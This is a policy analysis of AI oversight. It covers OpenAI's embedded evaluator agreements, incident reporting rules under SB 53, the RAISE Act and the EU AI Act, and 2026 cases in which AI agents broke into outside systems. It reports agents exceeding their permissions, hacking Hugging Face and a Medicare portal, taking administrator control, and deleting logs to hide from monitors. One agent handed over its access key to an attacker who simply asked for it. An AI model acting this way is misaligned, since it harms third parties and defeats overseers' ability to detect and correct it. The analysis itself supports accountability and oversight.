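But the rule gives OpenAI the most control over the facts that are hardest to prove without its staff. OpenAI might refuse an attestation because the engineer was mistaken or because the engineer was right, and readers can't tell which. Apollo could reduce the problem by publishing how many attestations it requested and how many OpenAI refused, so readers could see whether refusals were rare or common.

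The restriction on interviews seems harder to defend. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must bring OpenAI in before any substantive conversation. An employee worried about a safety problem therefore can't discuss it with Apollo in confidence. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR how employees help evaluators: "They tell you what you're missing." Evaluators who can speak only to approved employees may never hear about a problem that OpenAI overlooked. OpenAI had also recently dismissed three safety researchers over its information rules, which may make other staff reluctant to approach an evaluator.

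### METR's proposal and METR's agreement

METR had asked for much more. On 14 October, the day before Anthropic announced its terms, METR proposed that developers allow private staff interviews and timely publication, and be open about redactions and limits on access. METR's alignment assessment proposal, also from October, described how to work out the worst that a developer's agents might plausibly do. According to Mother Jones, METR thought evaluators should ideally get about as much access to code and infrastructure, including training code and simulation tools, as a staff researcher doing the same kind of work.

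OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope was "less expansive" than METR's proposal for a broad survey of misalignment. The agreement lets METR set its own priorities and design its own experiments, but only within one training run and the agreed access. METR will look for failures that OpenAI's existing tests and monitors may have missed.

METR's freedom inside the run is valuable, because an evaluator who can follow up a suspicious result is likely to find more problems than one who works through a fixed list. But the limit to one run is serious, because agents may behave well in that run while agents from another model, or on a different internal task, behave badly. METR had also wanted to analyse internal incidents, and gave the Hugging Face attack as its example. A second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, is meant to be broader than the summer exercise, but the parties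 have agreed on it only "preliminarily" and haven't settled its scope.

### Goodfire as assessor and supplier

Goodfire's work looks more like a service to OpenAI than an audit of it. Its researchers will use the company's own platform to monitor training runs, debug unwanted behaviour and improve alignment, and ITPro reports that their primary audience is OpenAI's researchers. Zvi thought it resembled contract work. He still welcomed the extra help, and there is nothing wrong with a developer getting advice on fixing its models.

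The same work becomes a problem if the public takes it as an independent check. If Goodfire helps correct a model's behaviour and then reports on how well the model behaves, it is reviewing its own work. It also has a product to promote, and a good result at OpenAI would be good advertising.

Zvi also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned the idea down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire's leaders aren't simply after OpenAI's money. But the possibility of another offer still creates a conflict of interest, potentially one of the largest in this field, because Goodfire has a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI if it might one day accept.

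### Is this employee-like access?

The assessors don't have employee-like access in the ordinary sense of the words. Von Arx pointed out that none of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. Mother Jones reported that in many cases OpenAI also approves each member of the research teams. The terms also differ from ordinary employment, where staff can usually speak to one another without permission and most stay longer than six weeks.

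Some of the critics have their own reasons to dislike OpenAI. The parent company of Mother Jones is suing it over copyright, and the three dismissed researchers all criticised the agreements. One of them, Tomek Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back." Another, Mikita Balesni, wrote that in his last week he had watched outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access and had asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's public commitment. But the critics' central factual claims don't rely only on their word. Apollo's own announcement describes the limits on interviews, and in its statement to NPR, OpenAI didn't dispute the lack of Slack access.

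OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list and can seek official statements about things they learn informally. It also described the agreements as a first phase, with public reports to follow.

This is plausible up to a point. A year earlier, OpenAI mostly wanted outsiders to confirm its claims, and it now says it wants them to "uncover failures we may not have anticipated". It has also announced further work with METR and Transluce. But OpenAI presented the agreements as support for its commitments under the White House Accord, and Zvi noticed that it didn't mention Altman's pledge. Altman set no date for employee-like access, so OpenAI can describe any shortfall as a first phase indefinitely. A better sign of progress would be Transluce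 getting its promised wider access early in 2027, or METR getting the monitoring assessment on terms it wants.

### How much do leaks justify?

Companies have good reason to worry about evaluators' security. Some of the best evidence comes from a post of 31 August in which METR (2026) disclosed two incidents of its own. In March, one of its researchers was running AI agents on a personal cloud server, behind a login page that an AI had helped write. A flaw silently disabled the login check. An attacker found the server and obtained an agent's access key to a developer's public models by asking the agent for it.

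The attacker used the key for three weeks and consumed about $600,000 worth of credits that the developer had given METR. METR was slow to notice because its own evaluations also use a great deal of computing, and it received no bill that might have alerted staff. The free credits contributed to a security problem as well as a possible conflict of interest.

In May, attackers who may have been looking for access to frontier models systematically probed METR's public systems. Around the same time, METR accidentally exposed a route to a database of unpublished evaluation data, which wrongly included some sensitive model outputs. An independent researcher reported the flaw. METR found no sign that the attackers had discovered it, and believed that no sensitive information had leaked in either incident. It has since hired a security lead and separated its public systems from its internal ones.

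METR generally took secrecy seriously. In February, METR (2026) had described a policy that sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and restricts the most sensitive material to small groups. It still had two near misses within months, which is a fair reason for a developer to hesitate before sending it secrets.

It is a weaker reason to limit what evaluators see on the developer's own premises, because both incidents involved systems outside a developer's control. OpenAI's summer pilot reduced that risk by keeping the work on the company's premises and devices. Evaluators would still remember what they learned, but so would employees, who can leave for a competitor.

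Anthropic's agreement is the best reply to the argument about leaks. Anthropic has much the same secrets to protect as OpenAI, and it knew about METR's incidents when it gave six METR staff nearly the same access as its own risk teams. Its decision suggests that a developer can protect its secrets without choosing every interviewee, though Anthropic may come to regret it, and a few weeks without a reported leak prove little.

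Google has been working on the opposite risk, that an evaluator's test prompts leak to the developer. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot in which, as Google DeepMind staff put it, "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". A developer that sees the prompts can train its next model to answer them well, and a government testing for hacking skills may not want to reveal what it is looking for. This protects the test, but it doesn't place anyone inside Google to examine how the company manages its models. Meta and xAI also signed the accord, but appear to have announced no embedded evaluators by late November.

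## Designing incident reporting: what counts, who is told and who investigates

An embedded evaluator sees only what its agreement with the developer covers. Incident reporting laws apply without any such agreement, but the developer's staff still decide whether an event meets the legal definition of an incident, and they largely determine when the developer "discovered" it.

Three sets of rules matter most for frontier developers. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed its final version in March. In the EU, Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, to report serious incidents. A voluntary Code of Practice sets out how to do so. Meta declined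 to sign the Code in 2025, but companies that don't sign must still report serious incidents under the Act.

### What counts as an incident

Under SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces, a developer must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or changes to or theft of them, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has become real;
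- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to elicit it and "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The risk counts only if the model would contribute by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same definitions.

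These definitions leave out some alarming events. If a foreign intelligence service stole the weights of the world's most capable model, the developer would not have to report the theft as a critical safety incident until it led to harm. The best argument for a narrow definition is that an office receiving thousands of reports about chatbot failures might miss the important one. This justifies excluding minor failures, but thefts of frontier weights are presumably too rare to overwhelm the office. SB 53's chapter on whistleblowers uses a wider definition, which includes a theft of weights that causes only property damage.

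The EU's definition covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, with no threshold of 50 people or $1 billion. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) also sets a deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches. It is difficult to tell what counts as "serious". The Commission published draft guidance on serious incidents in 2025, but the law firms Latham & Watkins, in *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*, and Freshfields, in *EU AI Act unpacked 30*, both pointed out that it didn't address the reporting duty for general-purpose models.

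The table compares the main terms. The EU deadlines come from the Code, which the law firm BCLP summarises in *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The four kinds of critical safety incident | The same four | Death, other serious harm, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights law; under the Code, also serious cybersecurity breaches |
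| Deadline | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Act: "without undue delay". Code: 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour duty, a suitable authority such as the police | A new office in the Department of Financial Services; for the 24-hour duty, a suitable authority | The EU's AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
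| Secrecy | Exempt from public records requests; anonymised annual summary from 2027 | Exempt from public records requests; anonymised annual summary from 2028 | Officials must protect confidential information; no duty to publish reports |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

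### One event under three laws

Imagine that in March 2027 a developer is using an unreleased coding agent internally. On 1 March an engineer notices a gap in the agent's activity logs. By 4 March the security team knows that the agent found a password, entered the servers of a German software supplier, copied some files and deleted log entries so that the developer's monitor wouldn't detect the intrusion. The intrusion injured nobody and cost the supplier €3 million. On 18 March a committee of the developer's staff meets to decide whether the company has to report it.

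In California, only the deception category could apply, because nobody was injured and the cost was modest. The agent deceived its developer to avoid monitoring, and nobody was testing it for deception, but the committee must still decide whether the event demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. One member argues that an agent willing to break into a supplier and hide the evidence might do the same to a power company. Another replies that it was taking a shortcut on a coding task and that the repaired monitor would catch it next time. Both views are defensible, and if the committee accepts the second, the company files nothing and no outsider learns that the committee met.

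If the committee decides that the event is reportable, the deadline depends on what "discovering" an incident means. The report is due on 19 March if the reporting period starts on 4 March, when the company knew the facts, and on 2 April if it starts with the committee's decision.

New York's rule removes some of this freedom. The 72 hours begin when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or when it learns enough to support a reasonable belief that one has. Officials could argue that the company knew enough on 4 March, which would make the report due on 7 March, eleven days before the committee met. A company can't safely delay the deadline by delaying the meeting. But the rule still covers only critical safety incidents, so the argument about catastrophic risk remains.

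Under the EU Code, the committee could skip that argument. If the intrusion was a serious cybersecurity breach, the company had to report it within five days of learning that its model was involved, so the report was due on 9 March. Its lawyers would probably dispute whether the breach was serious and whether EU law covers an agent that the company has never sold in Europe. Commitment 9 of the Code covers incidents "along the entire model lifecycle" (reproduced in Zacherl's unofficial online edition, *Code of Practice*, 2025). That suggests internal use counts if the company later sells the model, but it is less clear whether it counts if the company never releases the model.

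In the United States, both state laws would exclude the event if the agent had done all this in a test designed to see whether it would deceive its developer. The exclusion makes sense because developers would otherwise have to report their own successful tests. But it also gives them a reason to describe their tests broadly, since a test of "hacking and related behaviour" arguably covers a good deal of deception.

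All these deadlines also depend on the company noticing the event, so they may never begin for a developer that rarely searches its logs. In the Hugging Face attack, at least a week passed between the first problematic behaviour and OpenAI's realisation that its own models were responsible, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

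### What officials and the public find out

A report to California needs to contain only four things: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. A developer that learns more later may amend its report but doesn't have to. A company could comply with a few sentences. Those are probably enough for an emergency office deciding whether to send help, but officials would learn little from them about why the model did what it did.

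The EU Code requires much more. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), signatories must report the harm, the chain of events, the model's involvement, the corrective actions and a root cause analysis. They must send updates every four weeks until they resolve the incident, then a final report within 60 days. They must also look for incidents in media reports and research papers, and give users a way to report them. Companies need to prepare for this in advance. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission reasons that early signs of an incident are often "dispersed, ephemeral, and easily lost" by the time a company becomes aware of it.

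The public gets much less information. CalMatters (2025) reported that California would share the contents of incident reports with legislators and the governor, possibly after removing what companies call trade secrets, but would not release them under records requests. The statute permits officials to pass on individual reports but requires them to send only an annual report of anonymised and aggregated information. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the first annual report as due on 1 January 2027.

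It is hard to keep the annual report both anonymous and useful when there are only a handful of frontier developers. If it describes incidents in enough detail for other companies to learn from them, informed readers will guess who was involved, but a count alone teaches readers little. Customers can't use either version to compare developers, which benefits the developers that had incidents.

California's legislature justified the exemption by arguing that disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. Companies may also write more frankly to an official than to the public. These are good reasons to delay publication and leave out technical details, especially while other systems remain vulnerable, but weak ones for concealing the company's name permanently. Knowing which developer had a problem two years ago would rarely help an attacker.

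The maximum fine for failing to report an incident is much higher in the EU than in California. California and New York can fine only companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, although smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, or about 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above that threshold. The EU could fine a company with €20 billion in turnover up to €600 million. If that company's managers thought there was a 10% chance of being found out, the largest expected fine would be $100,000 for one violation in California and €60 million in the EU. Confidentiality partly makes up for the low fines in the American states, because a confidential report does less damage to a company's reputation than a public one.

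No one has a clear duty to investigate. California's SB 53 requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to review developers' reports and allows it to review reports from the public, but doesn't give it power to demand transcripts or run the model. Only the state's attorney general can sue for penalties. New York's office can write further rules, including on what information companies must supply after an incident, so it may become a more active investigator. The EU's AI Office has the strongest powers, since it can demand documents and evaluate models itself.

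Tech Policy Press' *The OpenAI Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight* argues that frontier developers still largely decide how incidents are disclosed. That is a fair description of disclosure to the American public. Platformer similarly noted that nothing required OpenAI to publish as much detail as it did about the Hugging Face attack.

### Why raw counts punish the careful company

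Even a complete and public list of reports would be easy to misread, because developers that monitor their agents more closely find more incidents. Suppose two developers' agents each cause 100 serious incidents in a year, and the developer that monitors closely finds 60 while the other finds ten. If both report everything they find, the more careful developer will appear six times as dangerous.

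The same problem can hide progress. A developer whose agents cause 100 incidents and whose monitors catch 30% of them will report 30. If it then halves the number of incidents and doubles the detection rate, it will report 30 again, and its managers may wonder whether better monitoring was worth the money. With the old monitors it would have reported only 15, so a manager whose bonus depended on a low count would have been better off without the improvement.

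METR's Frontier Risk Report documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder. The incidents included escapes from test environments, invented results and attempts to hide what the agents had done. These cases are good evidence that such behaviour happens at several companies, but we can't use them to estimate how common it is, because nobody knows how many similar incidents went unnoticed.

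An incident count is more informative if the developer also reports how much its agents did and what share of incidents its monitoring catches. It could estimate that share by staging incidents without telling the monitoring team. If the team catches 30 of 50 staged incidents, it probably catches about 60% of similar real ones, so 60 real detections would suggest about 100 incidents in total. This method will undercount incidents if agents hide their actions better than the staged cases do. A company could also make its monitoring look better by staging incidents that are easy to catch, so an outside evaluator should design them.

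### NASA's reporting system for pilots

Aviation dealt with a similar problem by making it safer to report. In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Washington and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

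The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started collecting reports of near misses in 1975. Pilots were wary of admitting mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so the FAA asked NASA, which had no power over them, to run the scheme. The Aviation Safety Reporting System began in 1976. A pilot, air traffic controller or mechanic sends NASA a description of what went wrong, and NASA's analysts may contact them for more details. The analysts then remove identifying information and send the reporter back the date-stamped part of the form with their name. NASA sends out warnings about urgent hazards and publishes the anonymised reports in a database.

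The stamped slip gives the reporter limited immunity. If the FAA learns of the violation from another source, it may still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it won't impose a fine or suspend the licence. The immunity doesn't cover crimes or accidents, and it applies only if the pilot filed the report within ten days, the violation was inadvertent, and the pilot had no other violation in the previous five years.

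The system receives many reports, but NASA warns against using them to estimate how often a problem occurs, because reporting is voluntary and some people report more than others. Its main use is to find hazards that nobody had noticed, and one good report may be enough to reveal one. An AI reporting system with the same purpose wouldn't need to rank companies.

As in NASA's scheme, the California office that receives reports doesn't impose penalties. But it can pass reports to the attorney general's office, which does, and SB 53 gives developers no immunity for reporting. Withholding immunity is probably right for companies. NASA's scheme protects individuals who made honest mistakes. If a developer could escape penalties by reporting accidents, it might keep deploying risky agents. Protecting an engineer who reports a near miss would be closer to NASA's scheme, and that depends on the rules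 for whistleblowers.

### The accident investigators

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates serious aircraft crashes and has been fully independent of the Department of Transportation since 1975. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes the safety rules and certifies aircraft. If it also led the investigation, it might have to judge whether its own mistakes contributed to the crash. The NTSB has no rules or certificates of its own to defend, and it often criticises the FAA.

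The NTSB can demand documents and testimony. It also invites the airline, the manufacturer and others to join an investigation as "parties", because their engineers know the aircraft best. Parties can't send lawyers to represent them. They help establish the facts and can comment, but the NTSB's own staff analyse the evidence and its board decides the probable cause. The NTSB then issues recommendations, which the FAA can reject. People suing for damages can't use the board's conclusions as evidence, which should make companies less afraid of what the report might say.

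This suggests a sensible answer to the argument that only developers understand their own systems. OpenAI's engineers could help investigators find the relevant records, as Boeing's do after a crash, without deciding which questions to ask or what to publish. A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, the online version of the METR and Redwood report, wanted companies to allow "NTSB-level access" voluntarily or face legislation requiring it.

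### What AI investigators would lack

The NTSB usually has evidence that no single company controls. It can examine wreckage, radar data, air traffic control recordings and the flight recorders that rules require airlines to install. After an AI incident, the developer usually holds the transcripts, the monitoring records, the training data and the model itself. If the developer loses or deletes them, investigators may have no other source of evidence.

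An outside victim may hold some of the evidence. Hugging Face's own forensic analysis of the break-in found that the AI had carried out about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, The Decoder reports. OpenAI couldn't have hidden the break-in. But if an agent sabotages a research project inside the company and deletes the logs, there is no outside victim who could investigate.

Legal powers don't fully solve this. After a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in January 2024, the NTSB asked Boeing for records of the factory work on it. Boeing replied that it believed nobody had created the records, and the factory's security footage had been overwritten. The NTSB could still examine the aircraft and interview the workers. Someone investigating an AI incident with a subpoena but no logs might have almost nothing to examine, so a duty to preserve evidence may matter more in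 AI than in aviation. That duty would have to cover the exact version of the model as well as the transcripts, because investigators may need to run the model again. SB 53 requires developers to keep for five years the unredacted information from documents they publish, but it has no rule on preserving evidence after an incident.

Someone investigating an AI incident would also have much less accumulated knowledge to draw on. Aviation investigators can compare a crash with decades of earlier ones, and they broadly agree on what a mechanical failure or a pilot's mistake looks like. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) adapts methods from aviation and similar fields that trace an accident through a chain of causes, from a company's practices to an individual's error. For an AI agent, the causes could include its training and design, mistakes in its reasoning, and the conditions it encountered,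 such as a malicious instruction hidden in a web page. The framework helps investigators decide which records to collect, but it doesn't give them a reliable way to tell which cause mattered most.

### Reports from outside researchers

People outside a company can find problems that its staff missed or preferred not to report. Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, summarise proposals by 34 researchers for making this easier. Their 2025 paper covers flaws, meaning reproducible weaknesses, whether or not they have caused an incident. Many researchers never report the flaws they find, or tell only one developer about a flaw that affects several.

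The proposed report form covers the system, the time, the flaw, how to reproduce it and which policy it violates. For a harmful output, the researcher should also measure how often the model produces it. Measuring the rate partly avoids the problem with raw counts. If a type of request defeats one model's safeguards in 2 of 100 attempts and another's in 40, readers can compare the two models without relying on either company's monitoring.

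Researchers also need legal protection, since companies' terms of service may ban "reverse engineering" or "automatic data collection", which good testing can involve. Longpre and Appel want developers to offer a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow published rules. But the company would still control those rules and could make them very restrictive. A safe harbour written into law would be harder to withdraw after an embarrassing discovery. Longpre and Appel also propose rewards for finding safety flaws, because many existing reward schemes cover only security.

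"In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough" proposes a Disclosure Coordination Center, which would receive reports and pass them to every affected developer, to businesses that use the models and to government agencies. It would eventually inform the public, after a delay long enough for companies to fix the problem. A company could ask for more time, but the Center would help decide whether to grant it, so the company could not keep a reported flaw secret indefinitely. The proposal is less helpful for internal models, which outside researchers can't test.

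### METR's proposal and a public registry

In a proposal published on 28 July 2026, METR called for companies to log internal incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading the investigation or at least reviewing it thoroughly. METR had an interest in this, since it was about to begin such an investigation at OpenAI and would be an obvious choice for others. Its proposal still deserves attention because few organisations have tried to do this work.

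The proposal included the questions about training and worse behaviour that OpenAI's agreement with the investigators left out. According to The Decoder, investigators would check, for example, whether a particular training run had rewarded similar behaviour, and then judge whether the company's planned fix would address the cause.

Suppose an agent deletes a log to pass a test. If training often rewarded it for passing tests by any available means, blocking access to that log won't remove the habit. An investigator would search the training data for similar episodes and run the model in slightly different situations to see when it cheats. METR also suggests experiments that remove parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour changes. These would give the most convincing evidence of a cause, but they could be very expensive for a frontier model, and a smaller model used instead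 might behave differently.

METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months and suggests first publishing the basic facts from a narrower one. This is sensible, but the company could benefit from stopping there, and public attention will have faded by the time anyone asks about the rest. Announcing a date for the full report in advance would make it harder for the company to abandon the work quietly.

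The proposal relies on companies to grant access and doesn't create an equivalent of the NTSB. A law could instead make an investigation automatic above a certain severity and have a public body choose the investigator. But the developer's classification of the incident would then matter even more.

A letter from scientists in October 2026 proposed an incident registry. A registry would be most useful if companies had to enter possible incidents before deciding whether they met the legal definition. In the hypothetical case of the coding agent, the developer would have made an entry on 4 March, and the committee would have had to record its reasons on 18 March if it decided no report was necessary. The technical details could stay sealed while the public saw the company's name, the date and whether the case was still open. Officials could examine a sample of the cases companies dismissed.

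## How AI developers reported their own incidents in 2026

No public registry of this kind existed in 2026, so outsiders have to piece together the year's incidents from company statements, press reports and a lawsuit. Five cases became well known, two at OpenAI and one each at Anthropic, Meta and Google. In most of them, an AI agent entered computer systems without permission during testing.

The table shows delays in days. Where only the month is known, it gives the shortest and longest possible delay. A dash means none of the accounts discussed below gives the date.

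| | Event | Company finds out | Victim or government told | Publication | First to disclose | Delays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July | 16 July (Hugging Face), 21 July (OpenAI) | Hugging Face | Start of attack to discovery: 9. Discovery to notice: 0. Discovery to OpenAI's announcement: 1 |
| OpenAI and the Australian Medicare portal | June | August | 10 September | By 6 October | OpenAI, to the government | Event to discovery: 32–91. Discovery to notice: 10–40. Event to notice: 72–101 |
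| Anthropic and three organisations | From April | – | – | 30 July | Anthropic | Earliest event to publication: 91–120 |
| Meta | – | – | – | August | Apparently Meta | – |
| Google | – | – | – | After press reports | The press | – |

### Hugging Face spoke first

OpenAI gave most of the dates in its August technical report. Its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face announced a security incident on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether its own data were affected.

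On 19 July a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI. While investigating this activity, which was not part of the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. They contacted Hugging Face on 20 July, the two companies compared what they had found, and OpenAI announced its agents' involvement a day later.

OpenAI acted quickly once it knew, but it found out partly by luck. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, there would have been no alert on 19 July to investigate. Hugging Face might then have connected the incident to OpenAI, because its own investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI therefore probably had little chance of keeping the incident quiet for long.

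OpenAI had also missed earlier warnings. On 26 May an internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and agents accessing the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to a hacking test but advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 5 July staff found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal software service, so they took the service offline and rebuilt it. The tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

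OpenAI took 55 days, rather than nine, to recognise what its agents were doing if the count starts from the first of these warnings. It conceded that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. The information had reached someone in the company, but OpenAI wrote that the leaders responsible for incident response hadn't known about the message board or understood the significance of the agents' communication.

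On 6 July, OpenAI told one outsider, JFrog, about the flaw that the agents had exploited in JFrog's software. Security teams have long reported flaws to a product's maker, and OpenAI did so within a day. It had no comparable practice for disclosing that its agents had seized control of one of its own systems, and the public learned of this only in August.

The agents also used services run by other companies during the attack. OpenAI named one of these companies, Modal, which confirmed that its platform had not been compromised. OpenAI identified another only as "Organization 1" and found no evidence of harm to it beyond the misuse of one customer's account. Readers can't check this finding with the organisation because they don't know which one it is.

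### The Australian Medicare portal

OpenAI was much slower to report the Australian case. In June, an agent entered a government portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI discovered this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 10 to 40 days after the discovery. The EU Code allows five days for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach, though it doesn't apply to notices sent to Australia.

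Accounts of what the agent reached differ in tone. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026) describes a health statistics portal, while IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* refers to non-public data from Australian government websites. Neither establishes that the agent saw any patient's records. A hearing in Australia covered the case on 6 October, 26 days after OpenAI's notice.

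OpenAI may have needed time to work out what an agent had done two months earlier. That is a good reason to delay a full account, but not a short warning, because the owner might need to secure the portal.

OpenAI may have acted differently in the Hugging Face case because Hugging Face already knew that somebody had broken in and had told the public, so OpenAI could gain little by waiting. In the Australian case, OpenAI apparently knew before the victim did and could choose when to disclose the incident. But this compares only two incidents at one company, and the older one was probably harder to reconstruct.

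### Anthropic, Meta and Google

Anthropic disclosed its own cases on 30 July. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations that went back to April, so the earliest case was at least three months old. The announcement came nine days after OpenAI's, which suggests that OpenAI's news prompted Anthropic either to search its records or to publish what it had already found. In September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth hacking incident.

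Meta followed with a statement in August. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta said they had found their AI systems hacking into places they shouldn't. Google confirmed a case only after the press reported it.

The Meta and Google incidents both happened during tests run by Irregular, a security company that evaluates AI models for developers. Evaluators can therefore cause incidents as well as find them. Measuring how well a model hacks requires giving it tools and targets and removing some of its restrictions, and a mistake in the test setup can let it reach real systems, even if the evaluator is independent of the developer.

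Because both incidents happened in the same contractor's tests, they are weaker evidence of poor controls at the two developers than two unrelated incidents would be. The developers still bear some responsibility, since they supplied the models and chose the contractor.

It is also unclear who should report such an incident. The contractor may notice it first, but the reporting laws in California, New York and the EU put the duty on the developer. The contractor may also be reluctant to report it, because it would have to explain its own mistake and could lose a customer. A contractor that tests models for six developers might discover a fault in its setup during one developer's test. If it tells only that developer, the other five may keep using the faulty setup, much as TWA's pilots never received United's warning about a dangerous approach. A contract could require the contractor to warn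 all its clients about a fault without naming the one whose test exposed it.

### California's lawsuit

California sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. The defendants are the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC and up to 100 parties that the state may name later. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, from the California Attorney General's Office, presents its allegations as "based on information and belief", and no court has ruled on them.

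The state brings two claims. The first is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI told the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. The second is that OpenAI's unsafe testing is a public nuisance, meaning something that harms a community or a considerable number of people.

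Neither claim relies directly on SB 53, although a breach of another statute can count as an unlawful practice under the Unfair Competition Law. SB 53's reporting duty mostly concerns deaths and injuries, and the attack on Hugging Face caused no reported injuries. The choice of claims suggests that few of the year's incidents meet SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident.

According to the state, OpenAI "recently admitted" to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state has since described the figure differently. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes Attorney General Rob Bonta calling the attack "only one of 80 known incidents". His office's announcement, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, refers to "at least 80 cyber incidents".

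These descriptions aren't equivalent, since a loss of control might be an attack on another company or an agent visiting a website it was supposed to avoid. IBTimes UK points out that OpenAI reported the cases itself and that nobody has confirmed 80 separate cyberattacks. According to NPR, the state says the figure exceeds both what OpenAI has told the public and what outside researchers have found. If so, the public record covers only part of what OpenAI knows.

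The state also alleges that OpenAI "thwarted" its investigation by refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about. According to the complaint, quoted in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026), OpenAI responded to subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. By the state's account, even subpoenas produced mostly what OpenAI had already chosen to disclose.

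OpenAI denies stonewalling. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company had briefed the attorney general's office several times and had not identified another incident as severe as the one at Hugging Face. He also said it had notified affected organisations and published detailed technical and independent reports, and that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major AI lab has identified.

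The incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google support his last point, but that point doesn't address the charge that OpenAI withheld information. Outsiders can't easily assess his statement about severity because they don't have the list. The state disputes that statement and, as Myrow notes, points to the Australian breach.

The two sides also give different accounts of how the Hugging Face attack was discovered. The state says OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. In its technical report, OpenAI attributes the discovery to its own alert on 19 July and its approach to Hugging Face the next day, although Hugging Face's public announcement had come first. OpenAI also reports that its staff had found the agents in control of an internal system on 5 July, which complicates both accounts.

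The penalties may matter less than the documents. California is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of 80 cases as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000. A court could count violations differently, and the state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, which could cost it far more.

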